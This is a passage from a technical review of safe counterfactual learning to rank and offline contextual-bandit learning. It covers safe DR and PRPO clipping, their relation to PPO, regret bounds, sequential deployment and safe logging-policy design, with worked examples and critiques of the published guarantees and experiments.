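Û(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_d { ω(d) R̂(d) + [ω(d)/ρ0(d)] · (cᵢ(d) - α_k R̂(d) - β_k) }

The first term is the regression's prediction. The second is based on the difference between each click and the click rate that the prediction implies. On average this difference is ρ0(d) times the error in R̂(d), so the second term cancels the error. The estimate is unbiased if, for each document, either the prediction is exact or π0 gives the document some exposure. "Doubly robust" refers to these two alternatives. It does not mean the estimate is robust to a wrong click model, because both terms use α_k and β_k. The estimate has lower variance than IPS when each prediction lies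 between zero and twice the true relevance.

Gupta and colleagues bound the variance of this estimator and apply Cantelli's inequality, as they did for the exposure penalty. The resulting method, safe DR, maximises

Û(π) - (1 + max_k β_k/α_k) · √( (2Z/N) · ((1 - δ)/δ) · d2(ω‖ω0) )

Here ω0(d) is the document's weight under π0, and Z is the total weight on the page. The 2 appears because the proof bounds the variances of the click and the prediction separately. The factor in front is needed because the estimator divides by ρ0, which excludes β_k, while the divergence uses ω0, which includes it. With the values in the table, the factor is 2.86, so the penalty is about four times the exposure penalty for the same Z and divergence.

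Gupta's *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) adds the missing term for variation between queries, the same one as in the earlier bound. The proof still treats documents as independent and covers only a policy fixed in advance.

### Clipping the weight of each document

PRPO works with the ratio ω(d)/ω0(d), which shows how much more or less prominent the new policy makes a document. Let r(d) be the document's estimated relevance multiplied by ω0(d). Without clipping, the learner would maximise the sum of r(d) · ω(d)/ω0(d), which is the estimated utility. PRPO instead maximises

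Σ f(ω(d)/ω0(d), r(d)), where

f(x, r) = min(x, ε₊) · r if r ≥ 0

f(x, r) = max(x, ε₋) · r if r < 0

(The published formula for r adds up the click corrections over all searches for a query but counts the regression's prediction only once. Averaging the corrections makes it agree with the estimator.)

The table follows one document that π0 places at rank 6. It uses the weights from NDCG, 1/log₂(rank + 1), with ε₊ = 1.15 and ε₋ = 1/1.15 ≈ 0.87.

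| New rank | Weight | Ratio | Value if r = 1 | Value if r = -1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.81 | 1.15 | -2.81 |
| 4 | 0.431 | 1.21 | 1.15 | -1.21 |
| 5 | 0.387 | 1.09 | 1.09 | -1.09 |
| 6 | 0.356 | 1.00 | 1.00 | -1.00 |
| 8 | 0.315 | 0.89 | 0.89 | -0.89 |
| 9 | 0.301 | 0.85 | 0.85 | -0.87 |
| 10 | 0.289 | 0.81 | 0.81 | -0.87 |

If the estimate is positive, moving the document up to rank 4 increases the objective, but moving it higher does not. Without clipping, the weight ratio in the objective would reach 2.81 at rank 1. For a policy that randomises, the gradient becomes zero once the document's average weight exceeds 1.15 × 0.356 = 0.410, which is its average weight when the policy places it fourth in 52% of searches and fifth in the rest. If the estimate is negative, the gradient becomes zero as the document moves down between ranks 8 and 9.

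Clipping works in one direction only. If a document with a positive estimate falls to rank 10, its gradient still pulls it back up.

### How PRPO relates to PPO

PRPO adapts proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). For an action with importance weight w and advantage A (an estimate of how much better the action is than the policy's average), PPO maximises

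min( w·A, clip(w, 1 - ε, 1 + ε)·A )

PPO's clipped objective equals min(w, 1 + ε)·A when A is positive and max(w, 1 - ε)·A when A is negative, which is PRPO's function with action probabilities in place of document weights. Applying PPO to whole rankings would fail for the same reason as a penalty on their probabilities. PPO collects new data after every few passes and measures change from the latest policy, whereas PRPO always measures change from π0.

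PPO has a second version that subtracts a multiple of KL(π_old ‖ π) instead of clipping. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the clipped version as more robust and easier to tune, but notes that it constrains only the sampled actions. A large enough estimated gain, even a mistaken one, can outweigh an additive penalty on any change, whereas clipping gives the learner no credit for moving a document beyond the limit, however relevant the document appears.

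### Removing an incentive does not enforce a limit

If every document's ratio did stay at or above ε₋, PRPO would have a strong guarantee. Relevance is never negative, so

U(π) = Σ ω(d) P(d is relevant) ≥ ε₋ Σ ω0(d) P(d is relevant) = ε₋ U(π0)

The policy could lose at most 13% of π0's utility with ε₋ = 0.87, and at most half with ε₋ = 0.5, whatever users clicked on.

However, the objective does not keep the ratios within the range. The total weight on a page is fixed, so promoting some documents demotes others. Suppose π0 ranks five documents A to E in that order, and all five have positive estimates, but A's is the lowest. PRPO rewards raising the weights of B, C, D and E by 15% each. These increases add up to 0.29, so A's weight falls from 1 to 0.71, well below the floor of 0.87. If A is in fact the only relevant document, the policy loses 29% of its utility, instead of the 13% it would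 lose at the floor.

Training a neural network can also move a document's ratio past the limit. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) found that importance weights exceeded 4 on almost all of their PPO benchmark tasks, although the upper limit was 1.2. An action beyond the limit has no gradient of its own, but all actions share the network's parameters, so gradients from other samples can move it further. They checked a million samples, and the condition for this held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. PRPO's network also shares its parameters across documents and queries, and its objective has no ratios to clip for a query that is not in the log.

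Wang and colleagues also proved that PPO's clipping cannot bound KL(π_old ‖ π), even when the sampled action's probability ratio stays within the clipping limits, because the probability of another action can fall to zero. They made the objective decrease as the policy moves further beyond the limit, and they based the limit on the KL divergence. PRPO makes neither change. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) notes that ratios that actually stayed between 0.5 and 2 would limit the total change in the policy.

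### What the proof covers

Under PRPO's safety theorem, for any tolerated difference Δ, some clipping range keeps the utility of the ranking that maximises the objective within Δ of the utility of π0's ranking. This assumes that no r(d) is exactly zero. The proof uses a single range, ε₋ = ε₊ = 1, and the argument is that any change to π0's ranking then lowers the objective. The best ranking would be π0's own, so the difference would be zero. An operator could get the same guarantee by not training a new policy. For wider ranges, the proof gives no formula relating the range to the possible loss of utility.

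The argument also fails when the estimates have different signs. Suppose π0 ranks A above B, with r(A) = -1 and r(B) = 1. Swapping them changes A's ratio to 0.63 and B's to 1.58, but clipping with ε₋ = ε₊ = 1 sets both back to 1, so the objective is 0 for either order. If A is relevant and B is not, the swapped ranking is 37% worse but gets the same score. Changing the clipping range doesn't help, because the objective never falls when a document with a positive estimate moves above one with a negative estimate. A very small penalty on any departure from π0 would break the tie when ε₋ = ε₊ = 1.

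In a short companion paper, *Proximal Ranking Policy Optimization for Practical Safety in Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2024) also formulate PRPO for plain IPS. In that version, every document without clicks has r(d) = 0, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### Results when the click model is correct

Gupta and colleagues reused the set-up of their 2023 experiments, but simulated clicks with the trust-bias values in the table. Relevance rose from 0% to 100% across the five grades, instead of from 20% to 30%, so each click was much more informative. The logs ranged from 100 searches to a billion.

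PRPO's lower limit was 100/N and its upper limit N/100, so the range widened as the log grew. Like safe DR, PRPO matched π0 within about 500 searches on every dataset and later reached the same quality as the unpenalised doubly robust estimator. Gupta and colleagues describe the differences between safe DR and PRPO as marginal. IPS with the trust-bias correction still fell short of the best performance after a billion searches. The 2024 abstract claims that both new methods outperform the original exposure penalty, but that penalty is not in the list of methods compared.

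Changing δ from 0.95 to 0.01 makes safe DR's penalty 43 times larger. The larger penalty kept the policy closer to π0 on smaller logs of two datasets but made almost no difference on Yahoo. Changing PRPO's range had a larger effect, which Gupta and colleagues consider an advantage because it gives operators more control.

PRPO's early protection probably came from limiting which documents reached the page rather than the order in which they appeared. The weights on the page run only from 0.60 to 1.00, so if π0 always displays a document, reordering can't change its weight by more than a factor of 1.67. After 167 searches, the clipping range exceeds that factor and restricts only documents whose weight can change by a larger factor, such as those that π0 seldom displays.

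### Results when users click the opposite way

For the adversarial test, Gupta and colleagues replaced each click probability with one minus its value, so users mostly avoided relevant documents. They left the learner's click model unchanged. On a large log, the estimated relevance of a document that π0 always shows at rank k then approaches

(1 - 2β_k)/α_k - P(d is relevant)

Better documents therefore look worse. A document's estimate lies between -1.86 and -0.86 at rank 1 and between 0.62 and 1.62 at rank 5, so the document π0 ranks first appears to be the worst on the page. An operator with a large log could spot the problem because the estimates at rank 1 are negative, which a probability cannot be.

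Safe DR's performance collapsed on large logs at every δ from 0.01 to 0.95, because a smaller δ only delays when the penalty becomes too weak. The original exposure penalty shrinks at the same rate, so it should fail too, although this experiment did not include it. Without any penalty, the doubly robust estimator performed so badly that most of its results fell outside the published plots.

The PRPO experiments used fixed clipping ranges from s to 1/s, with s set to 1, 0.65, 0.5 or 0.25. With s = 1, performance never fell below that of π0 after about 400 searches. With wider ranges, it fell below π0's by at most about 12% on Yahoo, 10% on MSLR and 20% on Istella, and levelled off after roughly a million searches. Clipping clearly limited the drop in performance, which safe DR failed to do.

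These losses are still hard to reconcile with the claim that PRPO "always maintains safety". Gupta's thesis defines a new policy as unsafe if it performs worse than the production policy, and PRPO did so at the wider ranges. The good result at s = 1 is also partly due to how training proceeds. Because the document that π0 ranks first has a negative estimate, demoting it would not lower the objective. The learner probably stayed near π0 because no gradient moved it further away, not because the objective ruled out worse rankings.

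### The cost of a fixed range

A fixed range prevents improvements as well as losses, however much data there is. Suppose every user would find a certain document relevant, but π0 shows it in only one search out of ten, at rank 5. Its weight is 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.06. With an upper limit of 2, the learner gets no credit for raising the weight above 0.12, which is equivalent to ranking the document first in 12% of searches. If π0 never shows the document, ω0 is zero, so the learner gets no credit for showing it at any finite limit.

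*BandPO* (2026) identifies the same problem in training language models with PPO-style clipping. A fixed clipping range limits each probability's change in proportion to its old value, so rare but good actions can hardly become more likely. For actions that are already likely, the upper limit can exceed 1, in which case it has no effect.

Gupta and colleagues therefore let s fall towards zero as the log grows, and compared several rules for doing so. The table shows the upper limit, 1/s, at three log sizes. The second row uses natural logarithms.

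| Rule for s | 100 searches | 10,000 searches | 1,000,000 searches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Stays close to π0 |
| 1/log N | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 | Improves slowly |
| 100/N | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | Safest on small logs, then approaches unclipped learning |
| 0.01/N | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | Less safe on small logs |

Widening the range makes PRPO depend on the click model again. Under the 100/N rule, PRPO with a million searches is close to the unclipped doubly robust estimator, which failed badly when users clicked the opposite way. The adversarial experiments used only fixed ranges, while the main results under the correct click model used the 100/N rule. Gupta and colleagues therefore have not shown that any single setting performs best when the click model is right and also limits the loss when it is wrong.

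## Regret bounds and repeated deployment

A confidence bound limits how bad a learned policy can be, but it doesn't measure how much better another policy would have been. The usual measure of that is regret. For a learned policy π̂ it is

L(π̂) - L(π*)

where π* is the policy with the lowest true loss in the class that the learner searches. If B in the two-action example truly succeeds 90% of the time, π* is "always B", and a learner that keeps π0 has a regret of about 0.39.

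Regret guarantees depend on which actions π0 took. *Full coverage* means π0 gives every action a probability of at least C in every context. *Single-policy coverage* means π0 gives a probability of at least C* to the actions of a particular policy, usually π*. In the original example, where A is the better action, C is 0.02 and C* is 0.98.

### Why a penalty needs only one well-covered policy

Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, split the regret into three parts:

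L(π̂) - L(π*) = [L(π̂) - L̂(π̂)] + [L̂(π̂) - L̂(π*)] + [L̂(π*) - L(π*)]

If the learner minimises L̂, the middle part is never positive. The last part is the estimation error for one fixed policy. The first part is the estimation error for the policy the learner picked, which the optimiser's curse makes large. An unpenalised learner can limit this error only if its estimates are accurate for every candidate policy, which is why earlier guarantees assumed full coverage.

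Now suppose that |L̂(π) - L(π)| ≤ R(π) for every candidate at once, and that the learner minimises L̂ + R. Then

L(π̂) ≤ L̂(π̂) + R(π̂) ≤ L̂(π*) + R(π*) ≤ L(π*) + 2R(π*)

The first and last steps use the error limit, and the second holds because π̂ has the lowest penalised estimate. The regret is therefore at most 2R(π*). A poorly covered policy may have a very large R, but this only makes the learner less likely to choose it.

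The same argument works with any other candidate in place of π*, so even if π0 covers the best policy poorly, the learned policy still does nearly as well as every candidate that π0 covers well. If π0 is itself a candidate, the learned policy is at most 2R(π0) worse than π0.

Jin and colleagues consider policies that choose one action in each context. Their penalty, R, is close to VRCRM's and is a multiple of the largest of three quantities. The first is √(d2/n), with d2 computed by the full sum over actions, as Bakker and colleagues later proposed. The second uses the average squared weight of the logged actions. The third allows for the sampling error in that average and is usually smaller. Because R uses the largest, a policy that avoids the logged actions is still penalised.

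With high probability, the regret is then at most of order

√(D ln(nK²) / (C* n))

K is the number of actions, and D, the Natarajan dimension, measures how rich the policy class is. It is the largest number of contexts for which the class includes every possible combination of choices, given two alternative actions per context. The team also proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method has a better worst-case rate under this kind of coverage.

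The corresponding bound for unpenalised learning has C in place of C*, which makes it seven times larger in the original example. If B were the better action, C* would also be 0.02 and the two bounds would be equal. The constants are also large. With only "always A" and "always B" as candidates, the theorem guarantees a regret below 0.1 at 95% confidence only with about 1.8 million records, even though π0 takes the best action 98% of the time.

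The bias from POEM's clipping weakens this argument, because with a fixed M it can break the last inequality however large the log becomes.

In a simulation with five actions, the logging policy took the best action 10% of the time and the second-best 80%. The penalty led the learner to miss the best action, though it found the second-best, while the unpenalised learner was more easily misled by the rarely tried actions. When the logging policy took all five equally often, the two learners did about equally well. In other simulations, where the logging policy seldom took good actions, both learned poorly.

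### Learning, deploying and learning again

Operators can collect more records from π0, but if π0 rarely takes the actions of π*, most of those records say little about π*. Zenati, Diemert and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, instead make each learned policy the next logging policy:

1. Deploy the current policy, πₘ, and record nₘ decisions with their propensities.
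2. Use this batch to find the policy with the lowest estimated loss plus λ√(V̂/nₘ).
3. Deploy that policy, collect a batch twice as large, and return to step 2.

With a first batch of 100 decisions, collecting a million records takes about 13 rounds. The version with a guarantee learns only from the latest batch, which avoids dependence between batches.

The objective has the same form as POEM's, with two changes. Each weight w, now measured against πₘ, becomes w/(1 + αw) with α = 1/nₘ, so no weight can exceed nₘ. V̂ is the sample variance of (w - 1)δ instead of wδ, where w is the corrected weight. It therefore measures uncertainty about the change from πₘ and is almost zero for πₘ itself.

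Write d2(π*, πₘ) for the second-order divergence when πₘ is the logging policy. The regret of the next policy is at most of order

√((d2(π*, πₘ) - 1) ln nₘ / nₘ)

plus a term that shrinks roughly like 1/nₘ. A logging policy closer to π* therefore makes the next round more accurate. For this to compound, policies with low regret must also be close to π*. Zenati and colleagues assume that, for some constants c > 0 and β between 0 and 1, every candidate satisfies

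c (d2(π*, π) - 1) ≤ (L(π) - L(π*))^β

This is a version of the Hölderian error bound used in optimisation. Substituting it into the previous bound gives a new regret of roughly √(old regret^β / n), so the old and new regret are equal at roughly n^(-1/(2-β)). The table omits logarithmic factors, except in entries that are purely logarithmic. Total regret is the sum of the regret from every decision.

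| β | Regret of the final policy | Total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/√n | √n |
| 1/2 | 1/n^(2/3) | n^(1/3) |
| 1 | 1/n | (log n)² |

A single batch from π0 generally gives a regret rate of 1/√n, so regret falls faster with repeated deployment whenever β is above 0. The learner doesn't need to know β.

### Why small steps can go further

Suppose each policy draws a number, such as a price, from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the mean of π* is 4 above that of π0. For two such policies with means s apart, d2 is exp(s²). Going from π0 to π* in one step gives a d2 of about 8.9 million, so even a million records from π0 would be too few to estimate the loss of π*. If the learner instead takes four steps of length 1, d2 is only about 2.7 for each step, and a few thousand records per step are enough. The learner can find this route only if each policy along it improves on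 the one before.

The two-action example has a similar pattern. With a d2 penalty and λ = 1, the two B successes led to a policy that takes B about 16% of the time. If the operators deploy it, the next 100 decisions will contain about 16 B records, compared with about two under π0. Suppose half of the A decisions succeed. If B's true success rate is 30% and 5 of the 16 succeed, the learner switches to "always A". If the true rate is 90% and 14 succeed, it switches to "always B".

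### When the sequence stalls

A log of 100 decisions from π0 has about a 13% chance of containing no B record. If it contains none, the same learner adopts "always A", so no later batch contains B either, and more rounds provide no evidence about whether B is better.

The theorem excludes the problem by assumption. All candidate policies must support the same actions, and for any action, the ratio of the probabilities that any two policies assign to it must stay below a constant W. Every policy in the class therefore covers every other, which is a stronger requirement than covering π* alone.

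Normal distributions with different means violate that assumption because the ratio of their densities has no upper limit. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to the paper's main illustration, which uses them. In the paper's experiments with label sets, each policy made 10% of its choices uniformly at random. With 22 labels, this guarantees each set a probability of only about 2.4 in 100 million, so a good set could go untried for a very long time.

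### Experiments with repeated deployment

The illustration has a known best policy, so Zenati and colleagues could count how many samples each method needed to reach a given share of the best possible result. Both methods used the λ from the theory, which is large and probably widened the gap between them by keeping the one-policy learner close to π0.

| Share of the best result | All data from π0 | Sequential |
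|---|---|---|
| 70% | 102,400 | 25,600 |
| 80% | 6.6 million | 51,200 |
| 90% | over 419 million | 204,800 |

They also tested two simulated problems with continuous actions and three of POEM's label datasets. The next table gives the average test loss after ten rounds, with standard deviations over ten runs. The losses on the label datasets are on a different scale from those in POEM's experiments.

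| Dataset | π0 | CRM, all data from π0 | Sequential CRM | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | -3.414 | -5.325 ± 0.068 | -5.575 ± 0.036 | -5.830 |
| Advertising | -0.431 | -0.594 ± 0.100 | -0.726 ± 0.020 | -0.739 |
| Scene | 0.353 | 0.233 ± 0.031 | 0.219 ± 0.009 | 0.179 |
| Yeast | 0.478 | 0.362 ± 0.044 | 0.294 ± 0.026 | 0.312 |
| TMC | 0.511 | 0.158 ± 0.034 | 0.146 ± 0.012 | 0.142 |

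Sequential CRM did better on all five tasks, but its lead on Scene and TMC was smaller than the standard deviation of the one-policy results. The team chose λ for both methods by test loss, so the scores are somewhat optimistic. On the label datasets, the sequential learner also reused its earlier batches, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Other methods that deploy repeatedly sometimes did better than sequential CRM. PPO scored 0.206 on Scene, and its forerunner TRPO scored -5.750 on pricing. Both did much worse than sequential CRM on TMC, where PPO scored 0.263 and TRPO scored 0.396.

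In the bell-curve problem, the sequential method gained most when π0 was far from the best policy. At those distances, the one-policy learner failed at every level of randomness tested.

### Choosing what to log

Repeated deployment exposes users to policies that nobody has run before. Operators can instead improve coverage in advance by designing a logging policy π that explores within a limit on lost reward. In *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, Zhu and Kveton (2021) minimise the largest value of 1/π(a) over all actions, while requiring π to earn at least a fraction α of the current production policy's reward, whatever the true rewards are.

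If we know only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, this requirement means that the policy must give each action at least α times its probability under the production policy. If it gave an action less than that, it would violate the requirement when that action was the only one with any reward.

A common approach follows the production policy for a fraction α of decisions and chooses uniformly for the rest. Zhu and Kveton show that this wastes exploration on actions that are already common. Their "water-filling" method first gives each action α times its production probability, then raises the smallest probabilities together until the total reaches 1. They prove that no other policy within the limit has a lower maximum of 1/π(a). The table uses their example with three actions and α = 0.8.

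| Logging policy | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Largest 1/π(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production policy | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 10 |
| 80% production, 20% uniform | 0.147 | 0.307 | 0.547 | 6.8 |
| As much uniform choice as the limit allows | 0.205 | 0.315 | 0.48 | 4.9 |
| Water-filling | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 3.8 |

In the two-action example with α = 0.95, water-filling raises B's probability from 2% to 6.9%. The chance that 100 decisions include no record of B falls from 13% to under 0.1%. If B's true success rate is 30%, the overall success rate falls only from 49.6% to 48.6%.

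This design aims for full coverage, which becomes harder with many actions because at least one of the K actions must have a probability of 1/K or less. The result of Jin and colleagues suggests concentrating on actions that π* might choose, and they propose using outside data to guess which those are. Zhu and Kveton can use known reward ranges to loosen the limit on some actions. They also give a repeated version that drops inferior actions in phases. Its regret is optimal up to logarithmic factors, and the number of policy updates grows only logarithmically.

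### Faster rates and other objectives

Girard, Bibaut and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits*, update the policy after every decision and learn from the whole log. Their objective is clipped IPS plus a penalty based on the average of (w - 1)², with clipped weights. They get a faster rate by assuming the same error bound as sequential CRM. For policies with a fixed number of parameters, total regret over T decisions grows like T^((1-β)/(2-β)), up to logarithmic factors, or like (log T)² when β = 1. These rates match those of sequential CRM, but the proof doesn't need the constant W. The clipping level rises as the log grows, and the bias from clipping is at most proportional to d2(π*, π) - 1, averaged over the policies deployed so far, so it shrinks as those policies approach π*.

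The error bound implies a form of overlap assumption, although the paper describes its theorem as free of any. Regret cannot exceed 1 here, so the error bound keeps d2(π*, π) below a constant for every candidate π. A policy class fails this condition if it contains a policy that never takes the actions of π*. The theorem also assumes that the learner minimises the objective exactly after each decision, although the objective generally has several local minima.

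One of the paper's experiments tests pessimism on its own by repeating Maurer and Pontil's comparison of penalised and plain selection with correlated successive observations. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the effective number of observations to a third. Girard and colleagues adjusted the variance penalty for this reduction and found that it clearly beat choosing the best average. The test used no importance weights, so it supports variance penalties in general more than CRM in particular.

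KL penalties can also give fast rates, but for a different kind of regret, measured on the penalised objective. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies learning from a single log collected by π0. The objective is average reward minus (1/η) KL(π0 ‖ π), the direction of KL that imitates π0. The learner subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each estimated reward, then maximises this objective. The main assumption is that the ratio of the optimal policy's probability for any action to π0's is bounded by a constant. π0 must also give every action a nonzero probability. The number of records needed to come within ε of the best penalised value then grows like 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in the earlier bound for this penalty.

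This regret compares the learner with the best *penalised* policy, which may be far from π*. In the two-action example with a true success rate of 90% for B and a KL coefficient of 0.5, the best penalised policy takes B only 7.7% of the time and succeeds 53% of the time. A learner that found it would have no regret by this measure, but an ordinary regret of 0.37. A smaller coefficient brings the two policies closer. However, the required number of records is proportional to η/ε, and reducing the penalty's effect to about ε requires an η of roughly 1/ε, which brings back the 1/ε² rate. Zhao and colleagues prove lower bounds which confirm that the slow rate returns when the penalty is weak.

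Some operators care more about bad outcomes than about the average. Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, use importance weights to estimate the whole distribution of rewards under each policy from a single log with known propensities. They then choose the policy with the best pessimistic estimate of a risk measure, such as the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. Regret falls like 1/√n up to logarithmic factors, the same rate as for average reward, if the log covers the best policy and the risk measure changes by at most a constant times the largest error in the estimated distribution. The log does not need to cover the other policies.

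When a policy takes an unsupported action in some contexts, Wan and colleagues assume the worst outcome there and still use the other records, whereas Jin and colleagues reject the policy. Wan and colleagues' claim that general risk measures are not statistically harder applies to the rate but not to the constant. For rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is 1 for the average but 20 for the worst 5% of outcomes, so an equally tight guarantee takes roughly 400 times as many records.
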